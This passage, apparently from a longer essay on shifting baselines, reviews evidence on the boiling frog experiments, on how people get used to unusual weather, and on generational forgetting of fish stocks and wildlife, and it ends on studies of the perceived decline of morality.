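The story of the boiling frog goes back to real experiments. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was searching for the location of the soul, reported that a frog without a brain stayed in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C. Heinzmann tested both kinds of frog and reported in 1872 that even an intact one would stay if the heating was slow enough. Carl Fratscher described similar results in 1875. In one of his tests the water warmed from 20 °C to 38 °C over two hours and 16 minutes, and the frog stayed until it stopped breathing.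 In another he turned up the flame partway through, and the frog became agitated and tried to get out.

William Sedgwick argued in 1888 that Goltz and Heinzmann got different results because they heated the water at different rates. Goltz had heated his by about 3.8 °C a minute and Heinzmann by less than 0.2 °C. In some tests of this period, the experimenters also held the frog in place with a hook or string. One frog that lay loose on a bed of moss did move when the water reached 38.5 °C, but by then the heat had stiffened its hind legs.

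Modern biologists reject the boiling frog story. *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* (Baird, 2012) cites the magazine *Fast Company* for the claim that frogs leap out no matter how slowly the water heats. The magazine interviewed scientists and ran its own test. Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist, told the magazine that a frog dropped into boiling water would die and that one in cold water would jump before the water got hot. Gizmodo's *Frogs are not okay with being slowly boiled alive* describes experiments by the zoologist Victor Hutchison, whose frogs jumped out of gradually heated water.

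"No matter how slowly" goes further than this evidence. The standard procedure that Hutchison described raises the temperature by about 1 °C a minute, more than five times as fast as Heinzmann did. Researchers in São Paulo ran a better test, warming bullfrogs in a dry container at rates as low as 0.17 °C a minute, close to Heinzmann's. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, but 8 of 15 severely dehydrated ones stayed and died. Fratscher's heating was slower still, at about 0.13 °C a minute, so the São Paulo result does not directly refute his. It does contradict the usual lesson of the story, because the normally hydrated frogs left at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the rate of heating did not affect the temperature at which they left.

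## How quickly unusual weather comes to seem normal

Unlike the bullfrogs in São Paulo, people may have no fixed temperature at which the weather starts to seem unusual. If they compare each season only with the last few years, a warming climate could keep seeming close to normal however much it had warmed. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) estimated how many years the comparison covers by measuring how often people mentioned the weather on Twitter.

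The researchers used 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users in the continental United States posted with a location between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a word list to find tweets about weather and checked 6,000 classifications by hand. They compared each county's weekly temperature with its average for the same week in 1981–1990, the earliest decade in their temperature data. They worked in weeks because people plausibly have a sense of what the end of March or the middle of November is usually like.

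Some places and seasons have warmed much more than others since the 1980s. This let Moore and colleagues test whether the same temperature drew fewer comments on Twitter where it had become common. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, seasonal patterns in each state and nationwide changes from year to year. People commented more on weather that was unusual for their area and the time of year. In counties where the previous five years had been warmer than the 1980s, people commented more on cold weather and less on warm weather, and people in counties that had cooled did the opposite.

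To find out how fast people adjust, the researchers gave each county and week a 15-year history of anomalies, meaning departures from the 1981–1990 average. They then fitted a distributed lag model, which estimates how much this year's anomaly and each earlier one add to the number of weather tweets or subtract from it. In simplified form, with A₀ for this year's anomaly and Aₖ for the anomaly k years ago:

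log(weather tweets) = β₀A₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + … + controls

Suppose a week 3 °C below the baseline raises the number of tweets about weather by 10 percent. Suppose also that this increase shrinks by 2 percentage points for each year from two to four years ago that had the same anomaly, and by 1 point for each such year from five to eight years ago. The increase is then 10 percent in the first cold year, 3 percent in the sixth cold year in a row, and zero in the ninth.

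These numbers are invented, but the real estimates have a similar pattern. In the coldest quarter of the sample, with reference temperatures below 13.6 °C, cold anomalies from two to eight years earlier made people comment less on a current one. After more than five unusually cold years in a row, people no longer remarked on the cold. Warm anomalies in the same sample showed the corresponding pattern.

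For hot weather, Moore and colleagues used the hottest quarter of the sample, above 28.3 °C, and kept only the weeks with relative humidity above 80 percent. Comments about unusual heat faded even faster in this sample, but the estimates for past years were less precise. When the researchers included drier places, the initial effect shrank and the uncertainty grew. They suggest that humidity may make heat unpleasant, or that the humid sample leaves out hot states such as Texas and Arizona, where air conditioning is common.

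The tweets span less than three years, and the estimates come from comparing places and weeks with different histories, not from following individual people for five years. A drop in comments is also ambiguous. A person may stop tweeting about a sixth cold February because it now seems normal, or because all their friends already know that Februaries have been cold lately, in which case the person has still noticed the change. News coverage may matter too, since people may comment on whatever journalists treat as unusual. Media organizations probably posted less than 5 percent of the tweets, but their influence on everyone else could be larger.

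### Less comment, but no better mood

Moore and colleagues considered two reasons why people might stop remarking on unusual temperatures. People might have adapted, for instance by buying warmer clothes or an air conditioner, so that the weather no longer bothered them. Or it might bother them as much as before but no longer surprise them.

To choose between these explanations, the researchers measured the sentiment of tweets that contained no weather words. They scored the language with two standard programs and subtracted negative sentiment from positive. Unusual cold in cold weather and unusual heat in hot, humid weather both made the tweets more negative. The effect persisted after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperature.

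This is close to the reverse of hedonic adaptation, because people's judgment of the weather appears to have changed while their feelings about it did not. Similarly, the residents near the new highway were no less irritated after sixteen months. But word choice in tweets is a rough measure of well-being, and people could have adapted in ways it does not capture, such as suffering fewer heat-related illnesses.

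Moore and colleagues call the combination a "boiling frog" effect. In their interpretation, people come to treat harmful conditions as normal and never take steps they would have chosen at the start. The tweets support the first claim but contain no information about what people did to protect themselves or which policies they supported.

### A century of warming against a moving baseline

The next step was to turn the lag estimates into a baseline. Moore and colleagues took the years in which a past anomaly worked against the present one, from two to eight years ago, and weighted each year's temperature by the size of its effect. With Tₖ for the temperature k years ago, the baseline is:

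B = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈, where wₖ = βₖ / (β₂ + β₃ + … + β₈)

Weather from two to four years earlier counted most. In the invented example, each of those years has a weight of 0.2 and each of the other four has a weight of 0.1, so the baseline is on average 4.4 years out of date. If the climate warms steadily by 0.05 °C a year, people will expect a temperature 0.22 °C below the current one. After 90 years the climate will be 4.5 °C warmer, but a typical year will still be only 0.22 °C warmer than people expect. The gap levels off, as it does in the earlier lag model.

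Moore and colleagues then applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations that run to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The temperature anomalies became very large relative to the 1981–2010 average but stayed slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline. In 26 percent of years they fell below zero on the moving baseline, which means people would find the weather cooler than they expected in those years, despite the century's rapid warming.

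The researchers conclude that the anomalies are not clearly distinguishable from zero. That is fair for any single year, but the years taken together contain more information. In a stable climate, about half of all years would be cooler than expected, so 26 percent is a marked imbalance. Someone who kept a record for 20 years would count about 15 years that were warmer than expected. If the years were independent, a stable climate would produce at least that many only about 2 percent of the time. A moving baseline therefore hides the size of the warming better than its direction, provided that people remember being surprised.

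The projection also relies mostly on how people talked about cold weeks between 2014 and 2016, although it forecasts their reactions to 80 years of warming. Moore and colleagues took the baseline from the cold sample because its estimates were more precise, and they argue that this choice is cautious because people seemed to adjust to heat even faster. But by late in the century, temperatures in this scenario would exceed anything in the data, and people might react differently once heat passed some physical limit. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues expect that people are less likely to get used to storms, droughts, wildfires and floods.

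### When someone asks about the trend

People tweet about the weather spontaneously, but in surveys they can be asked directly whether conditions have changed. Peter Howe and colleagues compared temperature records with answers collected in 89 countries for the Gallup World Poll in 2007 and 2008. People in places with rising average temperatures were more likely to say that their area was getting warmer. According to SciTechDaily, temperatures above the long-term local average were associated with a 7 to 12 percent increase in the likelihood of that answer.

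Howe and colleagues could not show that the weather caused the answers, but they argued that nothing else was likely to predict both the actual and the perceived warming. News coverage might do so, since journalists have more warming to report in places that warm. Whichever explanation is right, the result is compatible with the Twitter study. People with a short baseline would still be surprised by warmth more often than by cold, and a direct question may prompt them to think further back than they do when they post about a chilly morning.

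News plays a clearer role in a US study of record temperatures. Hyde and Albarracín (2023) found in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* that each record-hot day in a person's county strengthened their impression that excessive heat was getting worse, even after accounting for average temperatures and the number of extremely hot days. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where both worked, describes the survey in *Experiencing record-breaking heat days affects perception of weather trends, study shows* (2023). In December 2022, the researchers asked 1,605 US adults how that year's excessive daytime heat across the country compared with previous years. Going from no local record days to 16 shifted the answers by as much as the average difference between independents and Democrats. Average heat, severe weather and extreme heat that broke no record had no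 significant effect.

People can't feel that a day has broken a record, because a record is a comparison with every year since 1949, when the data began. They learn of it from the news, which may be why record days in winter had the strongest effect, since warmth in the coldest season makes a good story. News of a record gives people a 73-year comparison that their own sense of normal lacks. The number of records is also fairly good evidence of warming. In a stable climate, the chance that 2022 beats all 73 earlier years on a given date is 1 in 74, so a place should set about five daily records a year. Sixteen is more than three times as many, although hot days come in runs and a single place can set many records by chance.

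According to *Navigating climate perceptions through communication strategies*, from Penn LDI, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the effect was strongest among climate skeptics, Republicans and people who use conservative media. Yet record days had little or no effect on whether people believed in climate change. Hyde's explanation is that people revise their views about hot weather more easily because those views are not necessarily political.

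### Herders and villagers against the weather stations

Surveys that ask about several kinds of weather can show which changes people judge correctly. Tareen and Schlecht (2026), in *Do pastoral and agro-pastoral perceptions align with observed climate extremes?*, interviewed 198 heads of livestock-keeping households in Pakistan's Koh-e-Suleiman Range and compared their answers with weather data for 1980 to 2022. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

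| | Trend according to the study | Said increase | Said decrease | Said no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Increase | 83.3 | 1.0 | 15.7 |
| Warm spells | Increase | 82.8 | 1.0 | 16.2 |
| Cold spells | Decrease | 8.6 | 71.7 | 19.7 |
| Annual rainfall | Increase | 60.6 | 27.3 | 12.1 |
| Rain intensity | Increase | 84.8 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Floods | Increase | 87.9 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Drought spells | No change | 60.1 | 15.2 | 24.7 |

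The herders did well on temperature and badly on drought, where only 24.7 percent gave the answer the study counted as correct. The study's abstract puts the share who overestimated drought at 75.3 percent, but that figure includes the 15.2 percent who thought drought had become less frequent, so the correct share is 60.1 percent.

Even that may be too harsh. Tareen and Schlecht measured drought by the longest run of dry days in each year. That run lengthened by an estimated 0.57 days a year, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.209), so they counted it as no change. They counted the downward trend in cold spells as a decrease, although it was not significant either (p = 0.083). A herder may also mean something else by drought, such as thin pasture or an empty well, which can get worse in hotter years even if the dry runs stay the same length.

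The high scores also need some caution because "increase" was the correct answer for five of the seven variables, so anyone who thought that all weather was getting more extreme would have scored well. Most of the herders said that cold spells had decreased, so they were not answering quite so mechanically. But people who were right about floods tended to be wrong about drought (a correlation of −0.47), as one would expect if some people said "increase" to most questions and others said "no change".

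A survey in central Nepal is a better test, because the trends differed between places. *On people's perceptions of climate change and its impacts in a hotspot* (Phuyal, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compares a 2018 survey of 660 households at three altitudes with station data for 1981 to 2017. The hotspot is the Hindu Kush Himalaya, where warming is especially rapid. At all three altitudes, people correctly said that summers had become hotter.

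Their answers about winter matched the local records better in some places than in others. At middle altitudes, where the records clearly and consistently showed winters becoming less cold, most people said that they had. In the lowlands the measurements were mixed, and the answers split almost evenly between colder, less cold and the same. In the highlands people tended to say that winters were getting colder, although the records mostly showed the opposite. Some highland data were missing, and the number of frost days there had not fallen significantly. People seem to have tracked the winter trend best where it stood out most from the noise, as one would expect.

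People were most clearly wrong about heavy rain. At every altitude they said that it had increased, but the number of days with heavy rain had fallen slightly. Phuyal and colleagues suggest that people inferred the increase from floods and landslides, which had become more frequent in Nepal. Some of their other measures fit what people reported better. In the highlands, the heaviest five-day rainfall of the monsoon season had increased. People in Pakistan also reported heavier rain, and there the researchers counted them right. If people would have reported heavier rain even without a trend, their agreement with a weather station is weak evidence that they detected one.

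*Perceived changes in extreme weather among older people* (Riederer and Richter, 2026) used a survey that asked 3,170 people in Austria aged 50 and over how the weather had changed since their childhood. About 84 percent said the number of hot days had increased, 89 percent said average temperatures had risen, and 91 percent said there was less continuous snow cover. The respondents' average age was about 70, so many were reporting changes over half a century or more.

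Riederer and Richter did not check the answers against weather records, so the survey cannot show how accurate these memories are. It also cannot show that the answers came from memory. People aged 75 and over reported no more change than people in their fifties, although their childhoods were longer ago. The strongest predictor was environmental awareness, a score based on people's attitudes and support for climate policies, but on its own it explained less than 6 percent of the differences in people's answers. Riederer and Richter cite a US study in which people who paid little attention to global warming became more certain of it after experiences they connected with it, while people with strong views interpreted the weather to fit those views.

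### Believing in warming without having noticed it

Remarking on the weather, perceiving a trend and accepting that the climate is changing are separate outcomes, and evidence about one can be misleading about the others. The Twitter study measured the first, and the surveys in Pakistan, Nepal and Austria measured the second. The best source on the third for the United States is *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a regular national survey by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. In November 2025, 72 percent of the 1,146 adults surveyed thought that global warming was happening, 13 percent thought that it was not, and 47 percent said that they had personally experienced its effects. At least 25 percent therefore accepted that the world is warming without saying that they had felt the effects.

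In a simple first analysis, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to a county's temperatures relative to the moving baseline, even after they accounted for the county's warming since the 1980s. But when Howe and others reviewed 73 papers in 2019, they found mixed evidence that weather shapes opinions about climate change, with some support for a weak effect. Likewise, in the record-heat study, the hot days that changed people's view of the weather barely changed their belief in climate change.

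Many people can therefore believe in warming even though their own baseline covers only a few years, because they do not have to rely on it. Climate scientists keep the old measurements, compare the present with a fixed period, and average over thousands of places. Journalists and teachers pass on the result. A person who has stopped remarking on mild winters can read that the planet has warmed by more than a degree and believe it. Similarly, Johan in the village could call 35 kg a normal catch while accepting the harbor office's figure of 60 kg for 1995.

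So the third of the four conditions for an unnoticed decline, that no outside record corrects people, holds for some Americans on this subject but not for most. Only 57 percent knew that most scientists think global warming is happening, and 23 percent thought that scientists disagreed widely. Acceptance also depends on whether people trust those who keep and report the record, which is one reason political loyalties can influence it more than a hot summer does.

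People may also pay less attention to what they learn from the news than to the weather they experience. In the November survey, 44 percent of people said they never discuss global warming with family and friends. By April 2026, according to the spring edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), the share who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month had dropped to 39 percent, from a high of 57 percent earlier in the decade. The share who thought warming was happening went from 72 percent in November to 68 percent, a difference that sampling error could just about explain. Worry had not fallen, with 66 percent at least somewhat worried, compared with 64 percent before.

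## Forgetting between generations in fisheries and wildlife

Few fish stocks or bird populations have records as good as those for global temperature, so someone who wants to know what a river or coast used to hold often has to ask an older person. If nobody asks, losses can add up without any generation seeing the total. Pauly described in 1995 how each generation treats the stock at the start of its career as normal. If a stock fell by 20 percent during each generation's working life, each generation would then see only its own 20 percent loss.

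| Generation | Stock at start | Stock at end | Loss it sees | Loss since the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 64 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 64 | 51 | 20% | 49% |
| 4 | 51 | 41 | 20% | 59% |
| 5 | 41 | 33 | 20% | 67% |

After five generations, 33 percent of the stock is left (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although each generation has correctly measured a loss of one-fifth. If the fifth generation decides to restore the stock to what it was when they started, they will aim for 41 percent of the original level. If their teachers tell them how large the stock was when the previous generation started, they can see a loss of 36 percent. To see the full 67 percent, they need either a record of the original stock or an unbroken chain of accounts going back to it.

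The table assumes that people pass on nothing at all. Field studies try to find out how close that is to the truth.

### What counts as forgetting

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth, Rist and colleagues set two conditions for identifying the syndrome. The environment must have changed, and researchers must check people's perceptions against data on that change. If older and younger people's perceptions then differ, generational amnesia is a reasonable explanation.

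In the invented fishing village, the visitor could distinguish Elin's generational amnesia from Johan's personal amnesia and Marit's memory illusion only by checking the harbor record. The villagers could have given the same three answers even if the catch had always been 35 kg, in which case Elin and Johan would have been right.

Papworth and colleagues studied what people in a Yorkshire village knew about birds, and also studied hunters of wild animals in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. In the village, they found generational amnesia, the loss of wildlife knowledge between generations. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of the researchers warned that time can warp individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

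Many studies don't meet the two conditions. In *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013) reviewed 84 studies that compared what people of different ages knew about useful plants. They counted a study as evidence if younger people knew less and a resident or researcher mentioned that a plant was becoming scarce. Only 54 percent passed even that loose test, and the mentions of scarcity were mostly anecdotal. Another 37 percent provided no evidence, usually because they had no information on plant abundance. Hanazaki and colleagues also point out that learning takes time, so older people would know more plants even in a forest that never changed.

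### What fishers remember

Most of the early evidence comes from fishing communities. For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations in a region where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. When asked which species and fishing sites had been depleted, the old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as the young ones did. Few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common or that sites near the shore had ever been productive.

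The study found no sign that the rate of loss had slowed for the younger generations. If it had not slowed, a long list may largely reflect a long career, since someone who has fished for 50 years has had five times as long to watch species disappear as someone who has fished for 10. Like Pauly's fisheries scientists, the young fishers could describe the losses of their own time but knew little about what came before.

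Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues also asked each person about their best ever day for Gulf grouper. Old fishers reported catching up to 25 times as many on that day as young fishers did. A longer career gives more chances of a record day, but this explains very little of a gap this large. If the sea had not changed and daily catches followed an exponential distribution, a fisher with 8,000 days at sea could expect a best day only about 28 percent better than one with 1,000 days. Exaggeration may explain some more of the gap. The young fishers' ignorance of the earlier abundance is better evidence of amnesia than the record catches, which are mainly evidence about the fish.

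Asking all fishers about the same period avoids the problem of careers that differ in length. According to *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers tended to report a larger relative decrease since 1970 than younger ones. A fisher who started in 1995 can judge the change since 1970 well only if somebody has told him about the first 25 years.

The most detailed comparison comes from Arraial do Cabo, a fishing town in southeastern Brazil. Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014), in *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, interviewed 214 fishers there in 2007 and 2008. They classed line and beach-net fishers as beginners if they had fished for less than 16 years and as experienced if they had fished for more than 30. Spearfishing was newer to the area, so the limits for spearfishers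 were 8 and 15 years. The table shows how many overexploited species the average fisher named.

| | Beginners | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Beach net | 2.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Spear | 1.4 | 5.8 | 8.9 |

Career length does not fully explain the differences between fishers. Spearfishers with more than 15 years' experience named more species than line fishers with 16 to 30 years, perhaps because spearfishers see the fish underwater. The sampling may also have widened the gaps. Bender and colleagues found many interviewees by asking fishers to suggest others, and those fishers may have suggested experienced people with the best stories.

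Many of the beginners were aware of the decline. Of the 214 fishers, 177 said that the fish they caught had become less abundant. Even if the other 37 were all beginners, 33 of the 70 beginners recognized a decline. The generations differed much more in how many losses they could name than in whether they thought fish had declined.

Unlike many such studies, this one had independent data. Line fishers' memories implied that a good day's catch of bluefish had fallen from about 1,200 kg in the 1960s to 370 kg. Landing records from 1992 to 2008 also showed a decline. Divers counted fewer groupers from 1997 onwards and had not recorded one large parrotfish species since 1995. These records support the fishers' accounts of decline, but they begin some 30 years after the catches that the oldest fishers described, so they can't show whether a good day in the 1960s brought in 1,200 kg.

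The gap is sometimes narrower. In *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species and veterans named 5.4. Experience accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between people. For starfish, sea cucumbers and other invertebrates, the averages were 0.6 for novices and 3.9 for veterans. Forty percent of fishers with intermediate experience said that no seabed species had declined, while every veteran named at least one.

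### Animals that have disappeared

A complete disappearance makes a cleaner test of forgetting, because researchers only need to know that an animal was there and has gone, not how abundant it used to be. The Yangtze River in China has lost at least two very large animals. The last confirmed evidence of a wild baiji, a river dolphin, is a photograph from 2002, according to the Natural History Museum's *The baiji*. Researchers last recorded the Chinese paddlefish, one of the world's largest freshwater fish, in 2003. Mongabay (2020) reports that researchers later concluded the paddlefish was functionally extinct by 1993, with too few left to sustain the species, and completely extinct by 2010.

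Samuel Turvey took part in a 2006 survey for the baiji that found none. He went back in 2008 to ask local people what they knew about it, according to Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010). *Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities*, which he wrote with colleagues, reports the same pattern of shifting baselines in how people perceived the decline of local species. The communities were quickly forgetting the lost animals, and the baiji was already in danger of being forgotten only six years after it was last photographed.

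The generational amnesia in Yangtze fishing communities probably did not arise because older fishers had forgotten. In *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems*, Turvey, Risley and colleagues (2012) used more than 300 reports from these communities of when people had last seen a baiji, a paddlefish or a Reeves' shad, a once commercially important fish. Many people could therefore still recall a last sighting. But a fisher who was 25 in 2008 had been 10 when the paddlefish became functionally extinct, so he had little chance of ever seeing one.

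A young person who knows few plants can learn more of them over the next 30 years, but a young fisher on the Yangtze can learn about the extinct paddlefish only from other people or from records. Experience is therefore less likely to close a gap in knowledge of an extinct animal than to close most of the other age differences in this literature. But knowing that a species once lived in the river is only part of a baseline. Someone who has never heard of the paddlefish may still know that the river used to hold more fish.

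### Garden birds and the people who count them

Britain has much better records of its birds than most places have of their fish. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used these records to check 330 people's answers to online questionnaires about ten species. Participants ranked the birds by current abundance and by abundance when the participants were 18, and these rankings were compared with rankings from the counts, according to Jones's doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2021), which includes the study.

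Older people's perceptions matched the counts significantly better than younger people's. If the age difference had come mainly from older people exaggerating the past, their perceptions should have matched the counts less closely. Their task was also harder, since a 68-year-old had to think back 50 years and a 20-year-old only two. The result is some of the best evidence that an age gap can reflect real knowledge that younger people lack.

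An age difference in knowledge of past wildlife might reflect general expertise rather than experience of an earlier environment. When Jones combined British and Finnish data, judgments of how common birds were tended to be more accurate among people who recognized more species and among those who had watched birds for longer. A keen young birdwatcher may therefore know the past better than an older person who has never paid attention to birds.

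There is much less evidence of personal amnesia. To detect it, researchers need to know what conditions were like at a particular time in each person's life, and few studies have those records. Jones and colleagues looked for it among participants who thought the ranking of the birds had not changed since they were 18. If such a person's ranking matches today's counts better than the earlier ones, they may have projected the present onto the past. But someone who knew little about birds at 18 would give the same answers without having forgotten anything. Jones and colleagues emphasized their finding of generational amnesia.

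Pauly, however, coined the term to describe professionals, and the results for them are different. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, interviewed 44 people across England who managed or monitored birds or set targets for them, some as volunteers. They asked each person for the current, maximum and target numbers of six species. Answers did not differ significantly with experience for any of the species.

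The sample of 44 people is small. If they formed 22 pairs, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Jones and colleagues anticipated this objection and calculated that the differences they saw were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger sample had made them statistically significant. But with 22 pairs, the estimated difference is uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so moderate effects are hard to rule out.

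If all the respondents in a sample have lived through much the same changes in bird numbers, age can't predict much about their answers, so an effect is harder to detect. In a separate analysis, Jones found that samples with a restricted range could need up to 45 percent more people to have the same chance of detecting an effect.

The result still deserves some weight because the interviews covered the numbers that managers use to set targets, and less experienced managers were not aiming noticeably lower. One reason is probably that managers work with counts and do not have to rely on memory. When Jones and colleagues asked which species most needed conservation, experience seemed to affect the answers in a way that suggested generational amnesia for only one of the six species. That case involved "lifting baselines", in which people come to regard a larger population as normal.

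### Counting the studies together

The broadest evidence is Soga and Gaston's synthesis of 73 studies and 77 measures. Their search returned 843 studies, and they read 198 in full. When a study reported several results for one measure, such as perceptions of different species in the same place, they counted the measure for one side only if more than 70 percent of the results pointed that way. The table shows the count by subject.

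| Subject | Measures | Older people had higher baseline | Younger people had higher baseline | Unclear or conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Natural resource depletion | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Biodiversity loss | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 9 | 13 |

Older people had the higher baseline in 86 percent of the measures with a clear direction. If both groups were equally likely to have the higher baseline, a result this lopsided would almost never happen by chance. But equal odds are the wrong comparison for studies that ask people what change they have noticed, because Marit's and Elin's answers would differ even if both had perfect memories. Including the unclear results in the total lowers the share to 71 percent.

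In this method, known as vote counting, a study in which old fishers name 5.1 depleted species and young ones name 5.0 counts for as much as the one in Arraial do Cabo, where the averages were 10.5 and 2.0. A study with a few dozen participants also counts for as much as one with a thousand. Soga and Gaston used vote counting because the studies were too varied and reported too little statistical detail for a formal meta-analysis, which would have estimated the size of the effect. The effect sizes they mention vary widely. In Alaska, the share of people who thought water quality and availability had got worse was over 70 percent lower in younger generations than in older ones, but other studies found almost no difference.

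The studies were of moderate quality, averaging 2.0 out of 5. About half checked whether something other than age, such as gender, might explain the results. Only 16 percent justified their sample size, and none compared participants with people who refused to take part.

Older people had the higher baseline more consistently in studies of fisheries and other resources than in studies of climate. They had it in 22 of the 23 resource measures, none of which gave an unclear result. For climate, the figure was 24 of 42, or 24 of 31 without the unclear results. Soga and Gaston suggest that fish stocks may have declined more obviously, and that poor farmers may be alert to the weather at any age because their crops depend on it. They also suspect publication bias, because fisheries researchers often look specifically for an age difference and may not have published when they found none. In climate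 surveys, age is often just one of several variables, so a null result is more likely to be published.

Most of the studies had no detailed data on past conditions, so they would not meet Papworth and colleagues' criteria. Soga and Gaston think memory illusion is unlikely to have had a strong effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse. Older people are therefore unlikely to have invented the decline, but they could still have exaggerated it, as Marit did when she remembered catches of 200 kg.

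None of the studies followed people over time, which is a serious gap because two quite different histories can produce the same survey results. In the invented example below, young and old people say what they consider a normal day's catch, in kilograms.

| | Young, 1990 | Old, 1990 | Young, 2020 | Old, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling baseline | 60 | 100 | 35 | 60 |
| Stable age difference | 35 | 60 | 35 | 60 |

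In the first row, each generation keeps the baseline it started with, and the community's idea of normal falls as the oldest people die. In the second, people raise their estimates as they age, perhaps because they hear more stories or become more nostalgic, and the community's idea of normal stays the same. A researcher surveying in 2020 gets the answers 35 and 60 in both cases, and needs an earlier or later survey to distinguish the two. Soga and Gaston acknowledge this limit but still conclude that people's baselines are declining widely.

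Their sample also underrepresents most of society, since about four-fifths of the measures concern people such as fishers and farmers, who work with the environment every day. Only five measures concern biodiversity loss, so the case that people in general forget past wildlife relies heavily on a few studies, like the ones in Yorkshire and on the Yangtze.

### Two communities beside a forest

If environmental decline causes the age gap, the gap should be wider where the decline has been worse. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two rural communities in Pernambuco, northeastern Brazil. Sítio Cutia lies beside forest degraded by fires, logging and fuelwood collection, while Sítio Limeirinha is next to an 84-hectare fragment that a sugarcane company protects and patrols.

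The researchers showed residents pictures of ten native medicinal trees and asked whether each had become more or less available since their childhood or since they first used it. Answers from 85 people in Cutia and 125 in Limeirinha did not differ significantly between age groups in either community (p = 0.34 and p = 0.76, respectively). When residents listed the medicinal trees and shrubs they knew, some older groups listed more than some younger ones in both communities, but the analysis did not find clear evidence that this gap was wider beside the degraded forest.

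Da Silva and colleagues think that older people may have preserved the knowledge by passing it on. But an older person's childhood was longer ago, so if the trees had declined steadily and everyone remembered accurately, older people should have reported a larger change. The generations may have given equal answers because these trees had not declined much, and residents do grow many of them in small orchards. Or older people may have adjusted like Johan, since personal amnesia removes the difference between generations' answers. Satellite data confirmed that the area around Cutia had lost more forest since 2000, but nobody had counted the ten species over the residents' lifetimes.

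Da Silva and colleagues also mapped who had taught remedies to whom, and estimated how badly losing the best-connected age groups would disrupt the teaching. Cutia looked more vulnerable than Limeirinha. However, the analysis included only seven age groups in each community, and with only one community for each type of forest, any other difference between them could explain the result. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

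### Support for conservation

A lower baseline could weaken support for conservation by making the decline look smaller. In the first example, someone from the fifth generation thinks the stock has fallen from 41 to 33, while someone with the full record knows it has fallen from 100. If they are otherwise alike, the second person has more reason to accept a costly fishing ban.

Two studies suggest that people respond in this way. In Jones and colleagues' survey of garden birds, older people were more likely than younger ones to think that three declining species needed conservation action. Soga and Gaston also cite a 2018 study by Loren McClenachan and colleagues, which found that shifted baselines reduce people's willingness to pay for conservation. Researchers often use willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something, to compare how much people value things that have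 no market price.

Neither kind of result proves that the baseline causes the support. Someone who loves the sea will probably learn more about its history and offer more money to protect it. Older people may care more about familiar birds for reasons unrelated to remembering larger numbers, or may have more time to watch them. A result in three of the ten species is also limited evidence. Giving a random half of participants an accurate account of past abundance would separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of the kind of person who holds it. Researchers would also need to measure support again months later, because Soga and Gaston warn that giving people environmental information often has limited and short-lived effects.

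## Seeing decline where there is none

Older people who told researchers that nature used to be in better condition were probably right in most cases. People also say that others used to be kinder and more honest, but Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) argue in *The illusion of moral decline* that this belief is almost certainly wrong.

The two psychologists searched polling archives for questions about whether other people's morality had changed. They found 177 questions that pollsters had asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of these questions, most people said that morality had declined. The same was true of 86 percent of the 58 questions that 354,120 people in 59 other countries answered between 1996 and 2007. However, 59 percent of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

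In 2020, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 698 US adults to rate on a seven-point scale how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times. The average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. The drop from 2000 to 2020 was 0.71 standard deviations. Conservatives perceived more decline than liberals, but both groups perceived some.

A later study of 387 people went back to 40 years before each participant's birth. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024), a preregistered replication with 533 people, found nearly the same pattern. The table shows how the average rating changed from each date to the next.

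| Period | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 20 years before birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
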